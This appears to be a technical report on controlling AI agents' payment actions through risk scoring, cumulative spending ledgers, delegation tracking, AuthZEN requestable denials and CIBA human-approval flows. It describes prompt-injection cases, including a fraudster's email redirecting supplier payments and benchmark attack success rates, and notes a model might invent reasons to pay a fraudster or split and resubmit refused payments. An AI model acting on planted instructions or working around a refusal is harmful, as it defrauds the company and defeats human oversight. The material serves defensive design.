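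Version 3.0 still pools denials and cooldowns across everything the agent does. In a test with four tools, Fernandez simulated a prompt injection that made the agent request transfers repeatedly until the cooldown began. An hour later the cooldown was over, but the earlier denials still added 15 points to every request. An administrative audit that had previously scored 60 and gone to a person for approval now scored 75, and the engine denied it. Fernandez considers this a deliberate tightening after an attack, but it also means nobody can approve a legitimate audit, which the company may need at that point.

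Fernandez then checked how much the results depend on the thresholds, using 20 constructed requests and five settings. The strictest setting approved scores up to 29 and denied scores from 60, and the most relaxed approved scores up to 49 and denied scores from 80. The engine escalated or denied 75% of requests under the strictest setting, 70% under the default, and 60% under the most relaxed. No setting could have denied a request that the default approved, because the default approves only scores up to 39 and all five settings deny only scores of 60 or more. Fernandez takes the absence of such denials as support for the default, but it would have occurred with any set of requests. The test also compared each setting only with the default's decisions, without checking which requests were harmful, so it cannot show which thresholds are best.

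A requester who knows the formula can keep every request under the threshold, which is one reason to monitor whether requests ever reach it.

### Limits on totals

A limit on a total, such as "at most 2,000 euros a week to any new account", restricts the series directly. Enforcing it requires a running total, unlike a limit on a single action such as "at most 500 euros per payment". In their review of 89 sources on agent authorization, Surapani and colleagues name limits on accumulated effects as one of the two main unsolved problems, along with enforcement while the agent is running.

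Du and colleagues measured what such limits add by switching on RATION's controls one at a time. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded in 53.7% of runs without a defence. Limits on single actions, which RATION extracted from the user's request, reduced this to 22.4%, and limits on totals from the same request reduced it to 9.1%. Adding a list of permitted tools brought it to 5.9%, and adding limits from the historical baseline brought it to 1.4%. The last two kinds of limit, on totals and from the baseline, helped less on telecom tasks from a second benchmark, where totals from the request reduced attack success only from 17.2% to 14.7% and the historical baseline made no difference. When a run exceeds its baseline, RATION tells the agent to reconsider and raises the limit by half. It doesn't ask a person, although the paper suggests escalation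 to the user as an option.

Checking one agent's total is not enough if the company has many agents. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents at a company that could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable spending a day. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and a price alert gave all of them a reason to buy at once. Checks on individual orders approved every purchase, and the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. The same checks were safe with ten agents, but with a thousand the total reached 48 times the limit.

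A shared ledger kept spending within the limit at every size. It handles a purchase in four steps:

1. A pricing service that the agent cannot influence estimates how much of the money would be lost after refunds and other recovery.
2. The ledger adds this charge to the running totals for the agent, its workflow and the whole company.
3. If any total would exceed its limit, the ledger refuses the purchase or escalates it.
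4. Otherwise, it reserves the amount in all three totals, then confirms the reservation when the purchase goes through or releases it if the agent cancels.

The check and the reservation have to happen as one indivisible step. Suppose a company allows 50,000 euros a day in payments to recently changed accounts and has already approved 35,000. Two agents each request 10,000 at the same moment. If both checks read the old total before either payment is recorded, each computes a new total of 45,000 and passes, and the approved total reaches 55,000.

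The ledger was the safer method in the simulation, but it let through only 14% of the purchases in the rush, and ordinary purchases afterwards had to wait until the budget was renewed. Stopping the agents only once losses became visible let spending reach 2.2 times the limit when the loss data arrived late.

The ledger also depends on accurate prices. In one variant, the event that triggered the buying also cut the recoverable share from 75% to 25%, and actual losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the ledger still showed a safe total. Mohammadi regards pricing such linked losses as the main open problem. Linked losses are a realistic risk. In recorded runs from AgentDojo, another benchmark, a single planted instruction led an average of 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same external action.

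The Agent Control Protocol does not keep totals across agents. When Fernandez had five agents make the same transfer request on one shared account, each got two approvals before escalation, for a total of ten. Fernandez stresses that total approvals grow only in proportion to the number of agents. But proportional growth can still exceed a company's fixed limit, as it did in Mohammadi's simulation.

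Keeping the history in a separate database lets machines share it but slows the engine. In Fernandez's tests, the engine handled about 4,200 requests a second this way, compared with about 376,000 when the history was in local memory. The lower rate is still far more than a company needs for its invoices.

### Risk across delegation chains

Agents can also divide one harmful action among them. Suppose a mail agent reads the fraudster's message and passes on the new account number, a second agent enters it in the supplier register, and the accounts-payable agent pays the invoice. Each has permission for its own step, and none does anything unusual. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) uses the term session-level action risks for actions that look reasonable alone but should not go ahead given what happened earlier in the session, including what other agents did.

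Totals do not help here, since there is only one payment. The decision point needs information about how the request came about. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping separate records of authority, meaning who delegated what to whom, and of information, meaning where each piece of content came from. In the example, the authority record is in order, and only the information record leads back to an outsider's email.

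Wang and colleagues catch some bad sequences with rules about order. In their example, the system enters a waiting state after a bank transfer and reports a violation unless a manager approves within 60 seconds. They tested the whole framework on 1,000 synthetic scenarios. Rules of this kind work well for sequences someone has foreseen, such as a change of bank details followed by a payment.

A chain can also become dangerous after delegation. Suppose the company discovers on Tuesday that the mail agent is following an attacker's instructions, but the accounts-payable agent's token remains valid until Friday. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) separates the authority an agent received, *D*, from the part it may use at a given time, *E*(*t*), and requires that *E*(*t*) never exceed *D*. After a warning about the mail agent, the system can then suspend payments that depend on its work without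 cancelling the token or stopping unrelated payments. If the accounts-payable agent reads a malicious invoice, the system also reassesses the tasks of the agents that delegated work to it.

To apply this, the decision point needs an authenticated record of the delegation path and a current security status for every relevant agent on it. Khan and Syed assume that other software detects the compromise and reports it in time. They support the design with worked examples, not an experiment. If a required status is missing or out of date, the design denies the request by default. This is safe for a single payment, but a failure in the status service could stop every payment that depends on it.

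## How a decision point asks for human approval

Suppose the risk score of the 10,000 euro payment falls between the permit and deny thresholds. Under the October 2025 proposal, this triggers a CIBA flow, but the proposal doesn't specify which component starts it. The decision point can't, because it is not a CIBA client. It has to notify a client that the payment needs approval, and that client has to start the flow.

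### Who sends the CIBA request

The simplest option is for the agent itself to request approval. In *Access Control for Ambient Agents*, a tutorial from the identity software maker WSO2, an agent trades stocks for an investor. Its token includes the scope for reading prices but not for trading, so the trading server refuses when the agent tries to buy shares. The agent then sends a CIBA request that names the investor, who approves by email. The agent receives a new token and retries the purchase.

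An agent that skipped the CIBA request would get no trading token, so the server would refuse its trade. This protection would disappear if the agent's ordinary token covered trading, as the accounts-payable agent's token covers payments. The tutorial risks this by assigning the agent a role that includes the trading scope, which the agent may be able to request with its own credentials.

In the tutorial, a missing scope triggers the approval request, and no risk score is used. The investor in the story wants to approve trades over $1,000, but the server checks only the scope, so a $50 trade would need approval too. After one approval, the new token covers trades of any size for an hour.

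Auth0, another identity company, documents a version in which the agent's backend decides when to send the CIBA request. The backend is the software that runs around the model. If the developer writes that decision as ordinary code, a prompt injection can't change it. But if the developer overlooks a sensitive action, that action is unprotected unless the service that carries it out rejects the agent's ordinary token. Auth0's examples are fixed kinds of action, such as buying a flight, reading health records or deploying software.

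A gateway can also send the request, as Flex Gateway from the integration software company MuleSoft does. An administrator enables CIBA in the gateway's configuration. When an agent calls a protected resource, the gateway takes the user's identity from the agent's token, sends the CIBA request and waits for approval. It then returns the new token, and the client repeats the call. The agent can skip this only by reaching the service another way, so the payment service should reject calls that bypass the gateway. The trigger is again fixed, because the administrator sets protection per resource, not per request. MuleSoft's sample message to the user, "App 1 → App 2 access request", doesn't include an amount or payee.

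None of the three companies' documentation describes using a live risk score to trigger approval requests. Their products show that CIBA works for agents, but they don't show that anyone has connected it to the scoring in the October 2025 proposal.

The authorization server is the third candidate. In *AuthZEN Profile for OAuth 2.0 Token Issuance*, Gazitt (2026) proposes that the server query the decision point whenever a client requests a token, and issue the token only if the decision is yes. An agent with no other source of tokens cannot avoid this check, but the check happens only when the agent requests a new token. A payment token issued on Monday morning would still cover a payment to an account that changed that afternoon.

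The amount and the bank change are also difficult to handle because Gazitt requires the decision to depend only on five basic fields that identify the subject, the action and the resource. A payment amount counts as advisory context, which a later enforcement point has to check. The design suits deciding whether an agent should hold a payment token at all, but not whether this payment should go ahead. If a decision has to wait for a person, Gazitt refers to a separate draft in which the authorization server issues a deferral code and the client collects the result later.

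The gateway is the best of the three for the suspicious payment because it handles every payment, has the amount and the account number, and is not controlled by the agent. It still needs an instruction from the decision point before it seeks approval.

### The query and the answer

In the format that Gazitt and colleagues defined, the gateway's query could look like this (all values are illustrative):

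```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "agent", "id": "accounts-payable-agent" },
  "action": {
    "name": "pay",
    "properties": { "amount": 10000, "currency": "EUR" }
  },
  "resource": {
    "type": "supplier_account",
    "id": "supplier-417-account-2",
    "properties": { "changed_on": "2026-12-03" }
  },
  "context": { "time": "2026-12-04T09:30:00Z" }
}
```

The format requires only the types and identifiers of the subject and the resource, and the name of the action. The amount and the date of the change are optional properties. The shortest valid refusal is:

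```json
{ "decision": false }
```

Jordan (2026) announced in *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* that the OpenID Foundation's members had approved this format by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions. A final specification cannot be revised, so version 1.0 will not gain a third value between true and false. An instruction to seek approval has to go in the reply's optional context field, and Gazitt and colleagues leave the contents of that field to each implementer.

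The decision point could attach the instruction to a yes ("true, once someone has approved") or to a no ("false, but approval is possible"). The choice matters when a gateway does not recognize the instruction. Gazitt and colleagues allow such a gateway to reject a yes but do not require it to, so an older gateway might treat the conditional yes as a plain yes and send the money. The same gateway would block the payment if it received the conditional no.

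### From a denial to an approval

*AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) standardizes conditional denials. The profile is a working group draft and may still change. The abbreviation in the draft is ARAP, but the OpenID Foundation (2026) used AARP when it announced the profile's new status in June.

For the payment, the decision point's reply could be:

```json
{
  "decision": false,
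  "context": {
    "reason": "approval_required",
    "access_request": {
      "template": "changed_account_approval",
      "expires_at": "2026-12-04T09:40:00Z",
      "binding_token": "(signed text)"
    }
  }
}
```

This is a requestable denial, a refusal that also says the request could succeed after approval. The profile adds an access request service, which collects approvals. It can be part of the decision point or a separate system, such as the software a company already uses for approvals. The exchange then runs as follows:

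1. The gateway blocks the payment. It sends the access request service the subject, action and resource from its query, along with the binding token, which it must not alter.
2. The service checks that the request matches the denial and returns a task handle, which consists of an identifier and an address where the gateway can check progress.
3. The service puts the request to an approver. Meanwhile the gateway checks the address at intervals or waits for a notification.
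4. If the approver agrees, the gateway receives an approval object with its own identifier and expiry time.
5. The gateway sends the original query to the decision point again, this time with the approval object in the context.
6. The decision point evaluates the query afresh. The gateway releases the payment only if the answer is now true.

The binding token prevents a gateway from getting approval for a different request than the one the decision point refused. The decision point signs the token, which contains the subject, action and resource of the refused request, or a hash of them. If a compromised gateway took the denial for 10,000 euros and requested approval for 100,000, the service would find the mismatch and reject the request. The service compares the amount because it is a property of the action. It compares facts from the query's context field only if the decision point lists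 them in the token, so a company that put the account number in that field might get approvals that don't depend on the account. Where the service can look up the decision point's records, an evaluation identifier can replace the token.

The expiry time in the denial limits how long the gateway has to submit its request. In McGuinness's examples, the gateway has ten minutes. The approver can have much longer, because the task handle remains usable for hours or days, even if the gateway restarts or another process takes over. If the finance manager is on a long flight, the 10,000 euro payment waits, and the agent can still pay other invoices. If nobody answers before the task expires, the company doesn't pay. The gateway must treat any unrecognised status as not approved.

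The gateway may also need to supply extra information, such as a business reason for the payment. McGuinness forbids an automated gateway from inventing it. If the gateway can't obtain the information, it must pass the request to someone who can, or treat the denial as final. This rule is sensible because a language model could easily write a plausible reason for paying a fraudster.

An approval under the profile does not have to come from a person. McGuinness lists automated rules, risk engines and language models among the possible evaluators, and the status is "approved" whichever of them approves the request. A company that wants human approval has to configure the service to require it.

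### Why the approval is only an input

The decision point checks the request again after the manager approves it because time passes between an approval and its use. In *Authorization denied is no longer enough*, McGuinness describes how companies often handle a blocked agent today: someone clicks "approve" in a chat channel, someone else widens a list of permitted actions, and nobody removes the exception.

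Suppose the finance manager approves the payment at 10:05 and the bank reports the account as fraudulent at 10:10. If the approval alone authorized the payment, the gateway could still send the money at 10:15. If the decision point evaluates the request again first, it takes the bank's report into account and refuses. It should also give the gateway a reason, so that the gateway can request a new approval if the old one has expired or covers something else, try again shortly if a record has not yet been updated, or stop if current policy forbids the payment. The second evaluation adds one query per request, and only for escalated requests.

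The second evaluation works only if the policy permits a request that has a middling score and a valid approval. The supplier's bank details are still new, so the score is unlikely to have changed, and a decision point that used only the score would keep refusing the payment. If the score has since risen above the deny threshold, the policy should deny the request despite the approval.

A decision point that counts recent denials when it scores risk must also avoid treating a requestable denial as an ordinary one. The Agent Control Protocol treats escalation as a separate outcome, but in the AuthZEN format a requestable denial is still a denial. Under the protocol's formula, the payment scored 55, including 20 points for a recent bank change, and a recent denial adds another 20. If the decision point recorded the requestable denial like any other, the payment would score 75 when it came back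 with approval, which is above the level for automatic refusal.

### The owner and the manager

CIBA and the profile both let software wait for an answer from someone who is elsewhere, but they produce different things.

| | CIBA | Access request and approval profile |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The user named in the request | Any eligible approver, human or automated |
| What a yes produces | Tokens for that user | An approval for the decision point to consider |
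| Who makes the final decision | The authorization server | The decision point |
| How the approver answers | On an authentication device | Each company chooses |

CIBA suits cases where the approver is also the account holder, such as a self-employed designer whose agent pays bills from the designer's own account. The designer authenticates on a phone and approves the payment, and the authorization server issues a token for a payment the designer has the right to make.

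In a company, the person who runs the agent and the person who must approve its action are often different. Suppose an accounts clerk runs the agent, and the finance manager has to approve any payment to a recently changed account. A CIBA request names one user. If it names the clerk, the clerk approves their own payment, and the company loses its second check. If it names the manager, the authorization server issues a token for the manager. The agent would then pay in the manager's name, possibly with wider rights than the clerk has, and the payment service might record the manager as the payer. WSO2's trading server attributes each trade to the user named in the token, which is correct for an investor who owns the portfolio but wrong for a manager who only approved someone else's request.

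Under the profile, the subject of the query stays the same. The manager's yes produces an approval but no token, so the agent gains none of the manager's rights. Before the service reports an approval, it must check that the approver is eligible, including whether the company lets people approve their own requests. The OpenID Foundation gives a very similar example, in which an agent tries to pay a vendor more than a fixed amount, a manager approves the payment, and the decision point evaluates it again.

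McGuinness concludes that CIBA is the wrong tool when an agent already holds valid tokens, because authenticating the user again doesn't settle whether the agent should get more authority. The argument is convincing for the manager's case but less so for the designer's. A CIBA request can include authorization details that specify the exact payment, as Auth0's product allows, so the designer can consent to that payment rather than just log in again.

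The profile has a gap of its own. McGuinness deliberately leaves open how approvers learn of requests and answer them. A company could collect answers through an ordinary chat channel, and an agent with access to that channel might be able to approve its own payment. CIBA can fill this gap if the access request service acts as the CIBA client:

1. The decision point refuses the payment with a requestable denial, and the gateway submits an access request.
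2. The service selects the finance manager and checks that the manager is eligible to approve the payment.
3. The service sends a CIBA request that names the manager and describes the payment.
4. The manager authenticates and approves on a phone. The authorization server issues a token to the service, which uses it only as proof of who approved.
5. The service reports the approval, and the gateway queries the decision point again.
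6. If the answer is true, the agent's original call goes through with the agent's own token.

The token in step 4 should carry no right to make payments, and the service should never pass it to the agent. The decision point signals that approval is possible, the gateway passes the request to the service, and the service, as the CIBA client, starts the flow to contact the manager. The agent has no part in the approval and can't skip it. However, the company has to run one more service and keep it secure, because anyone who controls it can produce approvals.

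### What an approval cannot override

Some payments should be denied regardless of their risk score or who approves them. For example, a company might forbid payments to anyone on a sanctions list. The decision point should check such rules first and, if a payment breaks one, return a denial without an access request object. The gateway must treat that denial as final, so the manager never receives an approval request.

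The decision point applies the same rules during the fresh evaluation. If the supplier is added to the sanctions list after the manager's approval, the decision point refuses the payment even though the approval is still valid. An approval from an ineligible person doesn't count unless the company's policy explicitly allows the exception and records it. The profile also lets a gateway mark a request as an emergency, but only to request a faster route to a decision. Without that limit, a fraudster could get around the approval by writing "urgent" on the invoice, a common tactic in payment fraud.

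*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) adds a ceiling on an agent's authority, declared by the person or organisation behind the agent. The agent's actual authority can shrink or recover below that ceiling but never exceed it. If the company set the ceiling at 50,000 euros per payment, a manager's approval could not release a payment of 60,000. Someone would have to raise the ceiling first, and the company can allow fewer people to do that than to approve payments.

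Shajari also addresses the delay between the final decision and its effect, since an approved payment may wait in a queue before the money moves. In Shajari's example, a trading agent receives authorization for an order under version 41 of its authority. While the order waits, the agent's limit falls and the version changes to 42, so the enforcement point next to the broker rejects the order as out of date. Shajari tested this in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker, which show that the mechanism can work but not how it would perform in a real payment system.

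### A stronger login is not consent

A service can also respond to a risky request by requiring stronger authentication. In the OAuth step-up challenge (RFC 9470), the resource server rejects a token because the login behind it was too weak or too old, and specifies the authentication it requires. The client then has the user log in again. Gazitt and colleagues show how a decision point can signal the same need by returning a refusal that requires several authentication factors and a hardware key.

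This helps when it's unclear who is making the request. If the clerk's session comes from an unknown device in another country, a login with a hardware key is good evidence that the clerk is there. It doesn't help with the 10,000 euro payment, since the clerk could pass the strictest login without learning that the account number had changed.

Some products don't clearly separate authentication from approval. MuleSoft describes its CIBA feature as both step-up authentication and human approval of high-risk operations. In WSO2's tutorial, the investor's email has the subject line "Authorize Sign-in Request" and opens with a notice of a sign-in request for the account. The number of shares and the price appear only in the next sentence, so an investor who reads quickly could approve a $5,000 trade thinking it was a login.

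## The CIBA exchange, message by message

CIBA began among mobile operators. Fernandez, Walter and Nennker (2017) wrote an early draft, *OpenID Connect MODRNA Client initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow 1.0*, at Telefonica and Deutsche Telekom for MODRNA, the OpenID Foundation's working group on mobile identity. The final version, *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), is usually called CIBA Core and is dated 1 September 2021. By then some identity products had offered the protocol for a couple of years, according to IDPro's *Client-Initiated Back Channel Authentication Finalized*. CIBA Core lists as first uses a call centre authenticating a caller, a bank teller authenticating a customer at the counter, and a shopper approving a payment at a point of sale. CIBA is an OpenID specification and has no RFC number. Some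 guides call it "RFC 9126", but that number belongs to Pushed Authorization Requests, in which the client also sends its request straight to the authorization server but the user still continues in a browser.

CIBA has no browser step, so the prompt arrives on the user's authentication device, usually a phone. The caller, the bank customer and the shopper expect the prompt because they have just asked for something. The finance manager, who hasn't asked for anything, may first learn of the 10,000 euro payment from the prompt.

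In the exchange below, the client is the access request service that collects approvals for the gateway, and the user is the finance manager. All values are illustrative.

### The request

At 09:30 the decision point refuses the payment with a requestable denial, and the gateway submits an access request. The service then sends this message to the authorization server's backchannel authentication endpoint:

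```
POST /bc-authorize

client_id=approval-service
&scope=openid%20payment-approval
&login_hint=manager%40company.example
&binding_message=K7QM
&requested_expiry=600
```

The codes `%20` and `%40` stand for a space and an at sign. The service must also authenticate itself, because otherwise anyone could fill the manager's phone with payment requests. Here it does so with a TLS certificate when it opens the connection. Fernandez and colleagues recommend public-key methods like this one over a shared secret.

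The message must contain exactly one hint that identifies the user. Without a browser session, the server has no other way to find out whom to contact. A `login_hint` is a plain identifier, such as an email address or a phone number. The service could instead send an `id_token_hint`, which is a signed token from one of the manager's earlier logins, or a `login_hint_token`, which wraps the identifier in a token. If the service sends two hints, the server returns an error, even if both identify the manager.

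The scope must include `openid`. The other value, `payment-approval`, is made up for this example and does not authorize a payment. The service requests an expiry of 600 seconds, but the server may choose a different period.

The binding message helps the manager match the prompt to the payment. Other optional fields can carry a user code, which limits who can trigger prompts, or authorization details with the amount and payee. The service can also request a particular strength of authentication in `acr_values`. The server ultimately chooses the method, so a service that needs a strong login should check the level reported in the ID token.

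### The server's checks and reply

The authorization server authenticates the client, verifies the signature if the request has one, validates the parameters and looks up the user. If a check fails, it returns an error at once and the manager sees nothing. For example, `unknown_user_id` means that the hint matches no user, and `unauthorized_client` means that the service isn't allowed to use CIBA, so resending the same request would fix neither problem.

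The server must ignore any parameter it doesn't recognise, which lets new clients work with older servers. But if the service sent authorization details to a server that doesn't support them, the server would drop the amount and the payee without an error, and the manager would get a prompt that omits both. A company should test for this before it relies on the prompt.

If the request passes, the server replies immediately:

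```json
{
  "auth_req_id": "Vn3tX0q8LrYd2KcW9sHa5mJeBzUf",
  "expires_in": 600,
  "interval": 5
}
```

The `auth_req_id` identifies this request in every later message. Fernandez and colleagues require it to contain at least 128 bits of randomness, so that nobody can guess a valid one. Their example has the form of a random UUID, a common type of identifier with only 122 random bits, so a developer who copies it falls six bits short. This matters little in practice, because the server also checks that the identifier belongs to the client that presents it.

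The `expires_in` value counts from the moment the server received the request, so this request expires at 09:40. The `interval` is the minimum number of seconds between the service's polling requests for the result. The reply means only that the server has accepted the request. If a developer mistook its HTTP status, "200 OK", for the manager's approval, the service would release every payment that reached this point.

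### The prompt and the token

The server now contacts the manager's phone. CIBA Core doesn't specify how. *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows* (Kasselman, Fett and Skokan) mentions a push notification to a dedicated app and a text message with a link. The server also needs to know which phone belongs to the manager. *CIBA Push Device Binding* (Bandyopadhayaya, 2026), a draft that would standardize the link to device registration, points out that CIBA assumes the manager has already registered a device. A company therefore has to secure registration as well, because an attacker who registered their own phone in the manager's name would receive the prompts.

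At 09:33 the manager opens the prompt, authenticates with a fingerprint and taps "approve". CIBA Core requires this decision in addition to the login.

To collect the result, the service sends a token request:

```
POST /token

client_id=approval-service
&grant_type=urn%3Aopenid%3Aparams%3Agrant-type%3Aciba
&auth_req_id=Vn3tX0q8LrYd2KcW9sHa5mJeBzUf
```

The long `grant_type` value tells the server that this is a CIBA request. Because the manager has approved, the server returns tokens:

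```json
{
  "access_token": "(secret text)",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 120,
  "id_token": "(signed text)"
}
```

This `expires_in` is the lifetime of the access token and is unrelated to the manager's ten minutes. The ID token is more useful here because the server signs it and it identifies the manager and the client for which the manager authenticated. However, CIBA Core does not require the ID token to identify the request when the client collects it this way, so the service has to store the `auth_req_id` with the payment to be able to prove later which payment the manager approved.

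The server may also add a refresh token that lets the client get new access tokens without asking the user again. Issuing one when the user has approved only a single payment would be a mistake, so the company should configure the server not to do so.

The `auth_req_id` stops working once the server has returned tokens. If the connection breaks just as the server sends its reply, the service doesn't receive the tokens even though the manager has approved the payment, and a repeated token request gets an error. The payment then has to stay on hold until someone decides whether to ask the manager again.

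### Poll, ping and push

The service can receive the result in one of three ways, and it chooses one when it registers with the server.

| Mode | What the client must provide | What arrives | If a message gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | Only outgoing connections | The result, in reply to the client's repeated questions | The client asks again, unless the server has already issued the tokens |
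| Ping | An HTTPS address that the server can call | A notice with the `auth_req_id`, after which the client requests the tokens | The client can poll instead |
| Push | An HTTPS address secured well enough to receive tokens | The tokens themselves | The client cannot request them |

Polling requires the least of the client and works behind a firewall that blocks incoming connections. With ping, the client avoids hundreds of unnecessary polling requests but needs a publicly reachable endpoint to receive the server's notification. The client also creates a random `client_notification_token` for each authentication request, which the server must include in the notification.

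The server sends a ping whether authentication succeeds or fails. The ping contains only the identifier, so the service has to request the tokens to find out which happened. The server doesn't have to send a ping when a request expires, so a ping client needs its own timer to avoid waiting forever if the manager never answers.

Mobile operators wanted to keep push mode because some of their networks were too slow for a separate token request, according to a comment in *Modes supported*, a discussion in the OpenID Foundation's issue tracker. The drawback is an unusual security model. A client normally authenticates each time it collects tokens, but in push mode the server sends them to an address the client registered earlier.

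To make up for this, the server binds the tokens to the request inside the signed ID token. It includes the `auth_req_id` and a hash of the access token, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the token changes. If it sends a refresh token, it adds a hash of that too. When the message arrives, the client has to:

1. check that the notification token is the one it created for this request;
2. validate the ID token, including the server's signature;
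3. compare the `auth_req_id` in the ID token with the one in the message;
4. calculate the hash of the access token it received and compare it with the hash in the ID token.

An attacker who learned the service's address and its notification token could send a message but could not forge the server's signature. An old ID token from the manager's approval of a 50 euro payment wouldn't help, because it contains the identifier of that earlier payment request. The protection depends on the client performing the checks, and everything will still appear to work if a developer leaves them out.

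Polling is the sensible default for the payment. The service handles few requests at a time, and a five-second delay doesn't matter when a person has taken three minutes to answer. A company with many approvals open at once would do better to use ping, with polling as a fallback.

### How often to ask

The client must wait at least as long as the server's `interval` between token requests, or 5 seconds if the server gave none. The wait starts when the client sends a request, so if the interval is 5 seconds and the server answers "still pending" after 2, the client waits another 3. The client must never have two requests open for the same `auth_req_id`.

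A server can reduce the traffic by long polling, which means holding a token request open until the manager answers or a time limit passes. Fernandez and colleagues recommend a limit of 30 seconds. This is longer than the 5-second interval, so the client may send another request as soon as one times out. Over the 600 seconds in the example, ordinary polling takes up to 120 requests and long polling about 20.

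If the server returns `slow_down`, the client must add at least 5 seconds to its polling interval for the rest of the exchange. After two `slow_down` replies, a 5-second interval becomes at least 15 seconds. A client that keeps polling too fast may get `invalid_request`, after which it must not use that `auth_req_id` again, so a badly written polling loop can lose an approval the manager has already given.

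The service can also poll too rarely. The server returns an error for an expired request, so the manager must approve and the service must collect the approval before the deadline. Suppose the deadline is 09:40:00 and the service polls once a minute. If it polls at 09:39:10 and the manager approves at 09:39:40, the next poll comes at 09:40:10, ten seconds too late, and the manager wrongly believes the payment is on its way. The service should make its last request just before the deadline, and tell the manager if an approval came too late to count.

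### What each outcome means for the payment

The agent learns the result from the gateway. It needs clear instructions for each outcome, because it is the component that might try again.

| Result | Meaning | What the service does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `authorization_pending` | The manager has not finished | Asks again after the interval | Leaves this payment on hold and works on other invoices |
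| `slow_down` | Still pending, but the service is polling too fast | Adds at least 5 seconds to the interval | The same |
| Tokens | The manager approved | Validates the tokens and reports the approval | Waits for the decision point's final answer |
| `access_denied` | The manager refused | Reports the refusal and closes the task | Leaves the invoice unpaid and tells the clerk |
| `expired_token` | Nobody answered in time | Closes the task as not approved | Leaves the invoice unpaid and tells the clerk |
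| `transaction_failed` or another final error | The exchange broke down | Reports a fault and alerts an administrator | Leaves the invoice unpaid |

After a refusal, the agent should not resubmit the payment, split it into smaller ones or look for another approver. A language model that treats the refusal as an obstacle to its task might try all three, so the company should enforce this rule at the gateway as well as stating it in the agent's instructions.

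CIBA returns the same `access_denied` error whether the manager recognised a fraud or didn't understand the prompt. The company needs to tell these cases apart, because it should call the bank about a fraud but improve the prompt after a misunderstanding. CIBA has no field for the manager's reason, so the app or the access request service would have to collect it.

The server can also return `access_denied` in reply to the opening request, before anyone has seen a prompt. In that case it has applied a standing rule, perhaps against this client or this type of request. The service should log these rejections separately from the manager's refusals. Otherwise the records will show that the manager refused payments that never reached the manager's phone.

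The code `transaction_failed` exists only in push mode. With polling or ping, a failure can appear as an ordinary OAuth error or a failed connection. Extensions may add codes, such as `device_revoked`, which Bandyopadhayaya proposes for a request tied to a phone that the company has since blocked. An unknown code leaves the payment on hold because only valid tokens count as approval.

### Why expiry must count as refusal

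A manager who doesn't answer may be asleep, have a dead phone, or distrust the request and be ignoring it, so silence can't count as consent. If the company released payments after ten minutes of silence, a fraudster could get paid by sending an invoice at three in the morning, while the manager is asleep.

Expiry is still different from an explicit denial. The invoice may be genuine, and someone will have to deal with it. Repeating a token request is harmless, but if the software makes a new authentication request, the manager gets another prompt on their phone. The definition of `expired_token` nevertheless seems to encourage a new request, since it states that the client "will need to make a new Authentication Request".

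In Fernandez and colleagues' example, a request expires after 120 seconds. A service that used this value and retried immediately after each expiry would send 30 prompts an hour for one payment. If the manager had a 1% chance of mistakenly approving each prompt, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one mistaken approval would be 26% after one hour and 91% after eight. These figures are illustrative, and a real manager might make fewer mistakes after becoming suspicious or more after becoming tired. Automatic retries still give a single request many chances to be approved by mistake. Attackers who already have a password deliberately use the same method when they flood a user with login prompts.

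*OAuth 2.0 Device Authorization Grant* (Denniss, Bradley and colleagues, 2019) defines a related protocol in which, after a request expires, the client should wait for the user to act before starting again. The stated reason is to avoid needless polling, but the rule would suit CIBA even better, because a restart there also interrupts a person. For the payment, the service could tell the clerk that the manager did not answer and start a new request only when the clerk asks for one. The new attempt should also begin with a fresh evaluation at the decision point.

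### Approvals that take hours

Ten minutes is too short for a manager on a long flight. CIBA Core does not limit requests to 120 seconds or any other period, so the service could set `requested_expiry` to 28,800 seconds (eight hours), though the server may shorten this. *ConnectID FAPI Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication Profile 1.0 Implementers' Draft 2* (Postnikov, 2026) sets a default of 300 seconds for ConnectID, an Australian identity scheme, and leaves open whether this suits online card payments.

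Polling every 5 seconds for eight hours would take 5,760 requests. Polling every 60 seconds would take 480, and ping mode would take a single token request. The traffic is therefore easy to control, but after eight hours the prompt may be buried under dozens of other notifications. CIBA Core also defines no message for a client to withdraw a request. If the supplier cancels the invoice after an hour, the manager can still approve the request seven hours later, and the fresh evaluation at the decision point would have to detect the cancellation.

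A better design sends the CIBA request only when the manager is ready to review the payment. The access request can stay open for days before that. The service adds the payment to the manager's list of open approvals and sends one ordinary notification. When the manager lands, opens the list and taps "review", the service sends the CIBA request with a two-minute expiry. The prompt then appears while the manager is looking at the phone and expecting it, which also removes most of the need for automatic retries. The manager has to tap one extra time, and the list needs its own login so that strangers can't read the company's payments.

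*OpenID Connect Deferred Token Response Flow 1.0* (Jacobsen and de Oliveira Niero, 2026), a newer draft, also allows long delays, but for slow work the server does after the user has finished. The user starts in a browser, submits something like a photo of a driving licence and leaves. The server may then take as long as it needs to check it. The draft's example allows three hours, with the client polling every 60 seconds. In the payment example, the delay comes from the manager, who has not yet started on the request.

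### The financial-grade profile

CIBA Core leaves many choices to each company. *Financial-grade API* (Tonge, Heenan and colleagues, 2019) is a profile that narrows those choices for payments and other sensitive uses. The OpenID Foundation's members approved it in August 2019 by 52 votes to 1 (Jones, 2019, *Implementer’s Draft of FAPI Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Profile Approved*). Seven years later, the Foundation's *FAPI Working Group* page still lists it as an Implementer's Draft, together with a working copy, so its details may change even though CIBA Core is final.

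The approved text adds these requirements:

- The client must be able to keep its credentials secret, which rules out an app that runs entirely on a user's computer.
- The client must sign every authentication request, and the signed message may be valid for at most 60 minutes.
- The server must support polling, may support ping and must not support push.
- The request must contain enough detail to identify what the user is authorizing, or else a binding message.
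- The server must authenticate the user strongly enough for the operations that the token will allow.

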